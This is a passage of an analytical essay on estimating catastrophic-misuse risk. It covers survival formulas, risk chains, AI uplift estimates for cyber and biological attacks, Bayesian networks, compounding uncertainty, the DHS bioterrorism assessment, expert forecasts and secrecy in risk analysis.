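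Sotos also changed his assumption about the authors. In 2018 he counted them as people who could exploit a genetic technique that nobody had yet described, and he wrote that far fewer were engineering organisms. In 2021 he suggested that we might assume they could already create, or at least copy, a plague that ended civilisation. If all 180,000 had been able to do that since the end of 2015, with p at one in a million, civilisation would have had only about a 14% chance of lasting until now. Its survival is mild evidence that N, p or both are lower.

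### How a lower price adds actors

Sotos lists 2,755 fortunes of at least $1 billion, 228 of at least $10 billion and about two dozen of at least $50 billion. Across this range, the number of people who could pay a price B falls roughly as B⁻¹·². A tenfold cut in the price therefore multiplies the number of actors, N, by 10¹·², or about 16, and divides the median survival time by the same factor. The number of actors grows faster than the price falls because small fortunes are much more common than large ones.

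The next table is an illustration with p fixed at one in a million. Its last two rows extend the trend to prices below those Sotos considered.

| Price | People and families who could pay | Median survival |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | About 24 | 29,000 years |
| $10 billion | 228 | 3,000 years |
| $1 billion | 2,755 | 251 years |
| $100 million | About 44,000 | 16 years |
| $10 million | About 690,000 | 1 year |

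These rows describe how quickly the danger would grow if a means of destroying civilisation existed and became cheaper. They are not evidence that anyone can buy such a means at the price shown. The last row is hard to believe as a description of today's world, so either no such means exists for $10 million or hardly anyone who could afford it wants to buy it.

An actor can also have enough money for a nuclear weapon and still be far from able to build one. Nielsen (2023) contrasts hypothetical "easy nukes", which almost anyone could make, with the Manhattan Project, which cost more than $20 billion. On the trend above, about 75 people or families have that much money, but as far as anyone knows, no private actor has ever had a nuclear weapon.

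### Do the model's assumptions hold?

Sotos counts money in one case and skill in the other, although an attacker would need both. A billionaire has to find specialists and persuade or deceive them, and selling $1 billion of shares attracts attention. A scientist with five papers may have no money, no private laboratory and no way to spread a pathogen. Under Sotos's own rule, an actor counts only if it can both obtain and deliver the weapon, so he puts N at about two for nuclear weapons, even though their designs are comparatively well known. If one in 1,000 of his authors could meet this standard for a plague, N would be 180 and the median would rise from 3.8 years to about 3,900.

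The model also assumes that the weapon never fails, so p must include the chance of success as well as the chance of trying. Suppose one in a million is only the chance of trying, and 2% of attempts succeed, as in the rough calculation above for an engineered virus. The median time for the 180,000 authors would then be about 190 years.

Neither N nor p is likely to stay constant. If N grows by a fraction r each year, a median of m years shrinks to

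ln(1 + r × m) ÷ r

Growth of 2% a year shortens 251 years to about 90. Better defences would lengthen the time, and a vaccine that everyone had already received could reduce N to zero for one pathogen. Sotos replies that attackers could switch to another pathogen, and that a defence helps only if people make and distribute it in time.

The example of the 15% billionaire shows how much the estimate depends on treating all actors alike. When actors differ, the sum of their individual probabilities replaces Np, and the billionaire adds as much danger as about 160,000 ordinary members of the group. Finding and stopping that person would raise the median from 4.2 years to 251. If the danger is this concentrated, the number of actors is a poor measure of it, and good intelligence work may reduce it more than raising the price of the capability would.

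The assumption that actors behave independently is also doubtful. A war or a new ideology could make many people more willing at once, and a widely reported failure might inspire others to try. Scientists and rich backers who need each other are not separate actors, so analysts would need to count the teams they could form.

Sotos uses the formula to argue that a superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than people in nearly every field, would add little danger. With 3,000 capable biologists the median is 231 years, and one more actor shortens it by 28 days. His argument holds only if the AI is about as dangerous as one biologist. Sotos also equates an AI with a 5% yearly chance of ending civilisation to 50,000 biologists. By his own formula, that AI would cut the median from 231 years to 13, so it would add a lot of danger. His better argument is that software doesn't have to be superintelligent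 to give many more people a specialist's skills, which would raise N.

The choice of endpoint can matter more than any of this. Sotos describes Cooper's 2013 model, in which ten billion people each have a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of releasing a disease that kills about half of humanity. The population takes an average of 8,000 years to fall below 4,000. But those figures imply about 1,000 attacks a year at the start, so organised society would disappear almost immediately. The 8,000 years seem to measure how long a much smaller population, with far fewer attackers, could survive.

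### How rare is the motive?

Sotos assumed his one-in-a-million figure and thinks it is probably too low for biologists who know how to end civilisation, but the record of real attacks suggests it is too high. If 180,000 people had the relevant skills throughout the past 30 years, and each had a one-in-a-million yearly chance of carrying out a biological attack of any size, we would expect about five attacks over those 5.4 million person-years. The anthrax letters of 2001 are the only well-known attack in that period that investigators have blamed on someone with those skills. The chance of seeing no more than one attack would be about 3%, so a rate nearer one in five million fits better. The letters also don't seem to have been an attempt to kill as many people as possible.

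The true rate of attempts could be higher than one in five million, because there were probably fewer skilled people in the 1990s and some attempts may have failed without anyone noticing.

Scientists in the field also seem to think misuse is rare. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* reports on discussions with Swiss scientists from more than 30 academic institutes. Only one had been involved in a case of suspected deliberate misuse, and most rated the risk as very low compared with other criminal or terrorist threats. They pointed out that many of the tools had been available for years and that the anthrax letters were still the only large-scale case. But scientists can report only on the people they know, so the discussions provide little evidence about a sect or an angry stranger who might acquire the same skills with help from AI.

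*How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a different explanation for the record. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technical limits, and that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the technology were widely available. If so, p would rise as the technology spread, and the rarity of past attacks would be a poor guide to future risk.

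To separate the two explanations, analysts can look at people who already have the means. The anthrax case is some evidence that the motive is rare among scientists with access to dangerous pathogens, although their employers screen and monitor them. Airline pilots also have the means to kill many people. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed his plane, killing himself and 149 others, so Bostrom is right that some people with the means will kill many strangers and themselves. But almost no pilots do this, and wanting to kill everyone on a plane is very different from wanting to end civilisation. Hardly anyone has had the means to end civilisation, so there is no good data on how many would use them.

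The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In his reply to Bostrom, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, germs, computer hacking or anything else. He also worries that reasoning from extreme cases leads to bad policy. The death tolls of past attacks show no clear trend, which supports his doubt. AISI's cyber tests come closer to the data he asks for, because they show the cost of a complete simulated attack falling within months. However, they measure what a model can do on a test network, not damage in the world.

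### Many weak actors or a few strong ones?

Sotos gives every actor the same chance, while *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) makes it depend on the actor's power. The paper uses a risk chain, a series of steps from intention to a biological event, all of which an actor must pass. The chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve, from close to zero for the weakest actors to close to one for the strongest. The number of actors falls steeply as power increases, much as there are far fewer large fortunes than small ones.

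An invented example shows how the length of the chain matters. Suppose there are a million weak actors with a 10% chance at each step, 1,000 middling ones with a 50% chance and ten strong ones with a 95% chance. If everyone tries once, the expected numbers of successes are:

| Steps in the chain | Weak actors | Middling actors | Strong actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 250 | 9 |
| 5 | 10 | 31 | 8 |
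| 10 | 0.0001 | 1 | 6 |

A success most likely comes from one of the ten strong actors when there are ten steps, but almost certainly from the crowd when there are only two. *Who Should We Fear More* reaches the same general conclusion. If a biological event happens, the actor behind it is probably powerful, but weaker actors quickly become the most likely source as the number of steps falls.

Montague (2023) reverses the paper's main finding, reporting that the many weak actors are the main danger. According to Sandberg and Nelson's abstract, this is true only when the chain of steps is short. Montague also notes their warning that one step much harder than the others could overturn the conclusion.

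AI can remove steps from the chain or improve the odds at each one. In the five-step example, raising the weak actors' chance from 10% to 30% at every step raises their expected number of successes from 10 to 2,430. If AI can't help with one of the steps, the expected number rises only to 810. And if a weak actor has only a one-in-ten-million chance at that step, the expected number of successes among a million of them is 0.1, even if AI makes every other step certain to succeed. It therefore matters a lot whether chatbots can help with practical laboratory work as well as with written questions.

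A step that looks hard may have an easy way round it. Anterola and colleagues point out that attackers can sometimes choose between several routes, so multiplying a single low probability for each step understates the danger. If there are three independent routes past a step, each with a 10% chance of success, an attacker who can try them all has a 27% chance of getting past it. Anterola and colleagues also make each probability conditional on success at the earlier steps, because a team good enough to pass one step is more likely to pass the next.

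The risk chain treats motive as given, which favours the conclusion that powerful actors matter most. If the strong actors in the ten-step example were states that tried 1,000 times less often than the others, their expected successes would drop from 6 to 0.006. The main danger would then be the middling actors, perhaps well-funded sects, companies or terrorist groups. Almauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who complain that AI companies concentrate on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglect states and terrorist groups. Their complaint makes sense for attacks that still take many difficult steps.

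### How much harm does an AI model add?

Regulators and AI developers usually want to know how much extra harm a particular model would cause. In 2025, Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed a six-step method, which Anterola and colleagues apply to cyber attacks and biology. The table applies all six steps to one invented scenario.

| Step | Invented scenario |
|---|---|
| 1. Define the scenario | Small groups with up to $10,000 try to shut down a regional electricity company for a week |
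| 2. Build a risk model | An attack has three stages (getting in, taking control, keeping the power off), and all must succeed |
| 3. Estimate the baseline, without AI | 40 attempts a year; 20% × 10% × 25% = 0.5% succeed; $500 million of damage each time; $100 million a year |
| 4. Choose an indicator of AI capability | How often the model completes a simulated attack |
| 5. Estimate the uplift | With a model that succeeds 60% of the time, there are 100 attempts a year; 40% × 30% × 25% = 3% succeed; $1.5 billion a year |
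| 6. Combine the results | The model adds $1.4 billion a year; the analyst then adds other scenarios |

Harm rises 15-fold, because there are 2.5 times as many attempts and each is six times as likely to succeed. AI makes no difference to the last stage, where engineers work to restore the power. The calculation could also include help for defenders. If defenders used the same model to cut the attackers' chance of getting in from 40% to 25%, the added harm would fall to about $840 million.

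Anterola and colleagues would then adjust for who can use the model. If restricting access to selected customers cut exposure to 5% of its level under public access, the added harm would fall from $1.4 billion to $70 million. A model's test score isn't enough to decide whether its release is acceptable, because the same model could be above the limit when open to everyone and below it when restricted.

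Step 5 is the weakest because someone has to decide, with little data, what a 60% success rate on a simulated network means for an attack on a real company. Murray and colleagues want the indicator in step 4 to be directly relevant to the risk, confirmed by independent testers and hard enough that the best models don't already get the maximum score. AI models now pass cyber tests so quickly that few indicators will meet the last condition for long.

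Anterola and colleagues start their cyber estimate from about $500 billion of cybercrime a year without AI, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that public access to a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year, roughly $50 billion of it from common, low-skilled attacks such as email fraud. To keep the added harm below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access creates. These figures rest on the researchers' guesses and leave out any benefit to defenders. If AI helped defenders prevent three-quarters of the extra low-skilled attacks, the added harm would be about $31 billion.

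Their proposed threshold doesn't depend on those dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model, using 100 million tokens, could complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, at a rate distinguishable from zero. Higher thresholds would cover finding new flaws and breaking into well-protected targets without human help. The lowest threshold requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to stop a single lucky run from deciding the result. But with the type of interval they chose, one success is enough to meet that requirement, since even one success in ten attempts gives a lower limit of about 0.25%. To prevent this, the rule would need a higher cut-off or a minimum number of successes.

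For biology, Anterola and colleagues decline to give a number. They divide an attack into six stages and find that existing tests mostly cover the stages that depend on information, and that the stages that could matter most have no agreed tests. They also give no values for the number of attempts or the harm per attack. Declining to give a number is more useful than a precise guess because the laboratory trials have settled so little.

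Expected harm is an awkward measure for the end of civilisation because one very unlikely outcome can outweigh everything else. In the invented scenario, AI causes 2.8 extra successful attacks a year. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of starting a nuclear war that killed five billion people, the model would add 1.4 million expected deaths a year, and the $1.4 billion of damage would hardly matter. Nobody knows whether 1 in 10,000 is too high or too low, or by how much, but leaving the possibility out of the model in effect sets its probability at zero.

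### Bayesian networks

Jackson and colleagues propose Bayesian networks for cyber risk, which, unlike plain multiplication, give analysts a rule for what to change when a new test result arrives. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity, such as how capable a model is or how well prepared defenders are. Arrows show which quantities influence which, and a table at each node gives its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that influence it.

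Take the second stage of the invented attack, where attackers try to take control. Suppose that analysts think there is a 30% chance that a new model is good enough to help. Attackers succeed at this stage 30% of the time with a helpful model and 10% of the time otherwise, so the overall chance is

0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%

The model then completes a simulated attack. If a helpful model would do so 80% of the time and an unhelpful one 10% of the time, the chance that the model is helpful rises to

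(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 77%

The attackers' chance at this stage rises with it, from 16% to about 25%. This is lower than the scenario's 30% because the analysts still aren't certain that the model helps. Using 25% instead, with the other figures unchanged, lowers the added harm from $1.4 billion to about $1.2 billion.

Analysts can also use the network to reason backwards from an outcome. If they had no test result but learned that a group using the model had taken control of a real company's equipment, the chance that the model is helpful would rise from 30% to 56%. They can also change one number at a time to see which most affects the result, and so which new test or safeguard would be most valuable.

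Jackson and colleagues prefer this approach to fault trees, which are diagrams of how failures combine to cause an accident, because fault trees are harder to update. They also prefer it to Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs, because they say such simulation typically needs plenty of historical data. That contrast seems overstated, because Murray and colleagues' method uses Monte Carlo simulation with low, middle and high estimates, which experts can supply when there is no data. A Bayesian network needs the same kind of expert guesses.

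Researchers have used these networks for ship collisions, chemical accidents and damage to ecosystems, where serious events are rare and records are sparse. In those fields they can at least compare some predictions with what happened. Jackson and colleagues admit that no data set exists for checking a network on intolerable AI risks. They suggest asking experts whether the network leaves out anything important, comparing its results with other evidence, and giving it only older data to see whether it would have predicted the AI-assisted hacking campaigns of 2025.

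Passing such a test would be good evidence about ordinary hacking but much weaker evidence about the collapse of civilisation, which has no past cases to test predictions against. The network can keep experts' beliefs consistent with each other, but it can't show whether their initial beliefs were right. It can also become outdated if attackers find a route that isn't in the diagram, so someone has to revise its structure as well as its numbers.

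## Why do the estimates differ by orders of magnitude?

Estimates of the danger can differ by a factor of 1,000 even when they use the same formula. Sotos's formula gives civilisation a median survival time of just under four years if 180,000 scientists could end it, and just under 4,000 years if only one in 1,000 of them could. Part of the spread arises because analysts multiply the estimates for each step, which compounds modest uncertainties. Other causes are harder to fix, such as attackers who change their plans and models that leave something out.

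### How errors multiply

Suppose that a risk chain has five steps and that the estimate for each is uncertain by a factor of three. This means there is roughly a two in three chance that the true value lies between a third of the estimate and three times the estimate. Suppose also that the errors are lognormal, so that the logarithm of the true value follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of ln 3. If the errors are independent, the top of the 90% range for the product is

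exp(2 × 1.645 × ln 3 × √5) ≈ 3,200

times the bottom. If the errors all move together, 5 replaces √5 and the ratio rises to about 70 million.

| Chain | Top of the 90% range divided by the bottom |
|---|---|
| One step | 37 |
| Five steps, independent errors | 3,200 |
| Five steps, partly linked errors (correlation of 0.5) | 1.2 million |
| Five steps, errors that move together | 70 million |

Errors move together when they have a common cause. An analyst who overrates how much AI helps a novice will probably overrate it at every step. (In practice the top of the range is lower, because no probability can exceed 100%.)

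The width of a published range also depends on how much uncertainty the analyst assigns to each step. Righetti uses six parameters, from the number of people with the resources and intent to the number who might die. His 90% range for the annual probability of an epidemic with highly capable AI is 0.15% to 13%, an 87-fold difference. Five independent steps would produce a range that wide if each were uncertain by a factor of about 1.8. If each is really uncertain by a factor of three, the range should be far wider.

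Analysts who agree about every step can still publish different numbers if one reports the mean and another the median. With five independent steps, the mean of the product is about 20 times its median, because a few very high values raise the mean. When a report gives only a "best estimate", that number may be either one.

### An unknown motive

A similar problem arises when nobody knows p, the yearly chance that an actor who can end civilisation does so. Suppose all 2,755 billionaires from Sotos's 2021 paper have the means, and we think p is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 10 million. Three reasonable-looking calculations then give very different answers.

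| Calculation | Chance that civilisation lasts 100 years |
|---|---|
| Use the average p, about 1 in 200,000 | 25% |
| Find the chance for each p, then average the two | 52% |
| Use the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, 1 in a million | 76% |

Civilisation has a 6% chance of surviving if p is high and a 97% chance if p is low. Since the two values of p are equally likely, the correct estimate is the average of these chances, about 52%. Calculating the chance of survival from the average p gives too low an answer because the high value dominates that average.

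Sotos wrote that a spread in p would make survival less likely than his formula suggests. This is true if p differs between actors, though the effect is tiny when the probabilities are this small. If half the billionaires had the high p and half the low one, civilisation would have a 25% chance of surviving. But if they all share one unknown p, the spread makes survival more likely. An analyst therefore has to state whether a range for p reflects differences between actors or uncertainty about a value they all share.

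Surviving longer would reduce the uncertainty about p. In the example, a century of survival would raise the chance that p is the low value from 50% to 94%, but waiting that long would mean risking the destruction of civilisation.

### Attackers adapt

An attacker, unlike an earthquake, might look for the weakest building. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) completed its first assessment of bioterrorism risk, covering 28 biological agents. Its model followed an attack through 17 stages, and experts supplied thousands of probabilities for the choices and events at those stages. A typical path through the model had a probability of about one in ten billion and described an attack that could kill tens of thousands of people or more.

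A committee of the National Research Council reviewed the assessment in 2008. According to the review's chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, the model treated terrorists' decisions as random events with fixed probabilities, so the probability that they would choose a particular agent would stay the same even if scientists discovered that it was much deadlier than previously thought. Another chapter, *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, recommends models in which attackers see the defences and then pick whatever does the most damage.

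In an invented example, an attack would kill 1,000 people at one target and 800 at another, and a new defence cuts the toll at the first target to 100. If experts give each target a fixed 50% chance of being attacked, the expected toll falls by half, from 900 to 450. But an attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible would switch from the first target to the second, so the toll would fall only from 1,000 to 800.

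Five members of the committee, Parnell, Borio and colleagues (2008), argued more bluntly in *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* that the DHS method would have made the September 11 attacks look insignificant, because experts would have given small probabilities to both the target and the weapon. This is a little unfair, because any one detailed plot is unlikely in advance and the method adds up the risk from a great many of them. The better criticism is that the probabilities don't change with what attackers can see and want.

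DHS (2008) rejected much of the review after reading a draft. It said its experts had already considered terrorists' aims when they chose the probabilities. It also objected that the committee's approach assumes attackers know which choice will do the most harm, which even the US government, with its sophisticated models, can't always predict. Aum Shinrikyo's pursuit of plasma guns and earthquake machines supports this second objection.

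*Probabilistic risk analysis and terrorism risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010) defended using probabilities to assess terrorism risk but accepted that terrorists may adapt to defences. *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (Brown and Cox, 2011) answered that attackers often know things analysts don't, so analysts can't produce valid probabilities for what attackers will do.

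The two approaches seem useful for different purposes. A model of an attacker who always makes the most harmful choice helps a government find its weakest point, but it exaggerates the danger from people who are confused or badly informed. Fixed probabilities may describe today's known groups reasonably well but fail as soon as the defences change. Similarly, an estimate of how much harm is prevented when one company's AI model refuses to help someone will be too high if it ignores that the person can switch to an open-weight model.

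### The model itself may be wrong

A calculated probability is correct only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. A risk report provides only P(X | A). Suppose that a report puts this at one in a billion, that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and that a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The overall probability is then about one in a million, 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw.

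Ord and colleagues distinguish between flaws in the theory, the model and the calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age, because the physics of his time didn't include radioactivity. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out an important reaction, so the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the four to eight they expected.

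The DHS assessment may have miscalculated the expected number of successful attacks. If an attacker has already succeeded once, and each further attempt has a chance q of succeeding before someone stops the attacks, the expected total is 1 ÷ (1 − q), or ten when q is 90%. The National Academies committee found that the assessment's formula gave only 1.25, and that a replacement from the project's contractor gave 91. DHS said that only one of the errors the committee alleged was real, and that this one hadn't affected the results.

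Long arguments offer more chances for a mistake. A safety analysis for a particle collider in New York used about 30 steps to put the chance of a disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of containing one. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the analysis hadn't accounted for the fact that nobody would be around to observe a universe where such disasters had already destroyed the Earth. Their corrected estimate was lower, at less than one in a trillion, so correcting a flaw doesn't always raise the estimated risk.

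Very small numbers deserve the most suspicion. A physicist remarked that the chance of a black-hole disaster at a later collider was below 10⁻⁴⁰. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal study, objects that the chance of such a figure being wrong is far greater than the figure itself.

Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong raises very low estimates and lowers very high ones. With 180,000 capable scientists and p at one in a million, Sotos's formula gives an 83% chance that civilisation ends within ten years. Suppose there is a 90% chance that he has badly overcounted the people who could do it, and that the risk would then be 1%. The combined estimate is about 9%, which is still alarming, but most of it comes from the 10% chance that he is right.

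Independent arguments help more than extra detail in a single argument. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But analysts who read the same papers and consult the same experts may make the same mistake.

### Small attacks and large ones

There are many records of attacks that killed dozens of people and none of attacks that ended a civilisation, so analysts may be tempted to extend the trend from one to the other. Suppose that one attack a year kills at least 100 people, and that the number of attacks a year that kill at least x people is

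(100 ÷ x)ᵃ

where a is a number that analysts estimate from the record. The next table extends this trend to Bostrom's definition of devastation, the death of about 1.2 billion people.

| Value of a | Average wait for an attack that kills 1.2 billion |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,500 years |
| 1 | 12 million years |
| 1.5 | 42 billion years |

Raising *a* from 1 to 1.2 makes the wait 26 times as long, and with a record of 30 attacks, one could hardly tell those two values apart.

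The trend may also not hold for large attacks, because they can work differently from small ones. In the simplest model of an epidemic, each case infects R other people on average. If R is 0.9, one case leads to about ten cases in total before the outbreak dies out. If R is 1.1, most outbreaks that start from one case still die out, but one that takes off infects about 18% of the population, or 1.4 billion people worldwide. Past outbreaks that died out are therefore a poor guide to one that spreads only slightly more easily. The trend can also overstate the danger, because a bomber may run out of money or helpers long before reaching the scale it predicts.

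Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether a model predicts the right number of smaller disasters. A check of this kind using the anthrax letters suggested that one in a million was too high a yearly rate for biological attacks by skilled people. A model that fails the check needs changing, but one that passes may still be wrong about the largest attacks, because there is nothing to compare its predictions with.

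### How far apart are the experts?

Experts disagree widely even about attacks much smaller than the end of civilisation. *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, 2015) asked 59 experts how likely it was that a biological weapons attack would affect at least 100 people within ten years. The participants saw each other's anonymous answers and could change their own, but the answers still ranged from 1% to 100%, with an average of 57.5%. People with a background in biology gave lower estimates, and baby boomers gave higher ones than younger participants.

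No such attack is publicly known to have happened in those ten years. Unless one remains secret, the people who answered 100% were wrong, but the average answer of 57.5% left a 42.5% chance of no attack. In an earlier survey, done for the American senator Richard Lugar in 2005, experts put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 29% on average, according to a Johns Hopkins APL review (2024) of writing about the survey. No nuclear attack happened in that period either. If both averages had been right and the two events were independent, there would have been a 30% chance that neither attack occurred. The two results are mild evidence that experts overestimate these risks, but far too weak to use for correcting their estimates.

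Estimates of extinction risk differ even more. In the 2022 tournament, the median biological risk expert gave engineered pathogens a 1% chance of causing extinction, while the median forecaster with an excellent record gave them 0.01%. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that both groups still thought AI and nuclear weapons were more likely than biological threats to cause a catastrophe or extinction.

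Neither the experts' estimates nor the forecasters' are clearly reliable. People who think a risk is serious are more likely to spend their careers on it, so the experts' estimates may be skewed upwards. The forecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolved quickly and often enough to score. Telling a 1% chance from a 0.01% chance by results alone would take about 300 comparable questions, and nobody could score a forecast of extinction that came true.

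New evidence has changed the estimates only a little. After learning the results of Hong's laboratory trial, forecasters lowered their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large epidemic from 0.3% to 0.2%. The trial tested only one of the steps that lead to an epidemic, so people who disagree about motive or about how epidemics spread had little reason to change their minds.

### Are such uncertain numbers worth having?

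One objection to these estimates is that they look more scientific than they are. Parnell and colleagues criticised the DHS assessment for using detailed epidemic models, which created an illusion of precision because data for many of the inputs didn't exist for any of the agents.

The usual reply is that people have to decide anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that when doing nothing is itself a choice, decision-makers have to work with rough and disputed probabilities. It compares AI risk with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The engineers who warned NASA before the launch had no large statistical trials to rely on either. The paper also considers the worry that a large enough imaginary disaster could justify almost anything, however unlikely the disaster. It answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny, but this is a weak answer for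 anyone who doubts those probabilities.

A more practical approach is to ask how high a probability would have to be to change a decision. Suppose a programme costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of an epidemic that would kill 2.5 million people, Righetti's central estimate. If a government will pay $1 million to save a life, the programme is worthwhile when the yearly chance of the epidemic is above

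$100 million ÷ (0.5 × 2.5 million × $1 million) = 0.008%

A forecaster who puts the chance at 0.2% and one who puts it at 2% should both support the programme, although their estimates differ tenfold. One who puts it at 0.005%, as at least a quarter of the forecasters initially did, should oppose it. So the disagreement matters for some decisions but not others. Jackson and colleagues want thresholds for AI risk to be quantitative and to include the uncertainty, so that developers can tell when they are getting close to them.

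The estimates can be biased as well as uncertain. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Background on Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) says that assessments have concentrated on worst cases and given little attention to what is known about real adversaries. In a separate criticism of a government commission, the Center argued that fictional scenarios often used unrealistic values for diseases and ignored how hard it is to organise an attack. Aum's experience suggests that this omission is serious. The Belfer Center's *Better Threat Assessments Needed on Dual-Use Science* similarly finds that many American assessments emphasise narrow technical details over the social and scientific conditions that affect whether terrorists can use a technology.

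### Secrecy makes errors harder to find

Ord and colleagues think having other people repeat a calculation is probably the best way to find errors in it. Secrecy can make this impossible. The US government originally classified the DHS assessment as secret and released only parts of it for the review. DHS had also divided its results by an undisclosed number so that the average risks from the 28 agents added up to 1. Readers could see which agents ranked highest, but not how many deaths DHS expected. The National Academies committee pointed out that if a defence had cut expected deaths from every agent by two-thirds, these results would have stayed the same.

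Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of which step stops most attackers would also show an attacker where to concentrate. The organisers of the 2022 forecasting tournament put a question about pathogens in a separate survey rather than the main competition because of such concerns. That probably gave participants less opportunity to challenge each other's reasoning.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* suggests treating information as high-risk if it would significantly increase someone's ability to cause harm beyond what widely available information already allows. By that standard, analysts could publish much of what outsiders need to check an estimate, including the assumed budgets, number of attackers, overall chance of success and formulas. For example, the committee disputed the formula for repeated attacks without needing details about any weapon.

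Some inputs would still have to stay secret, and only reviewers with security clearance could check them. But the Belfer Center found that intelligence analysts who assess biological threats have only limited, ad hoc relationships with scientific advisers. AI developers face a similar problem when they test whether a model can help someone build novel weapons, since publishing the questions and answers could help an attacker. Unless a developer lets independent specialists examine that evidence in private, outsiders can't tell whether a low risk estimate means that the model is safe or that the test was too weak to detect the danger.
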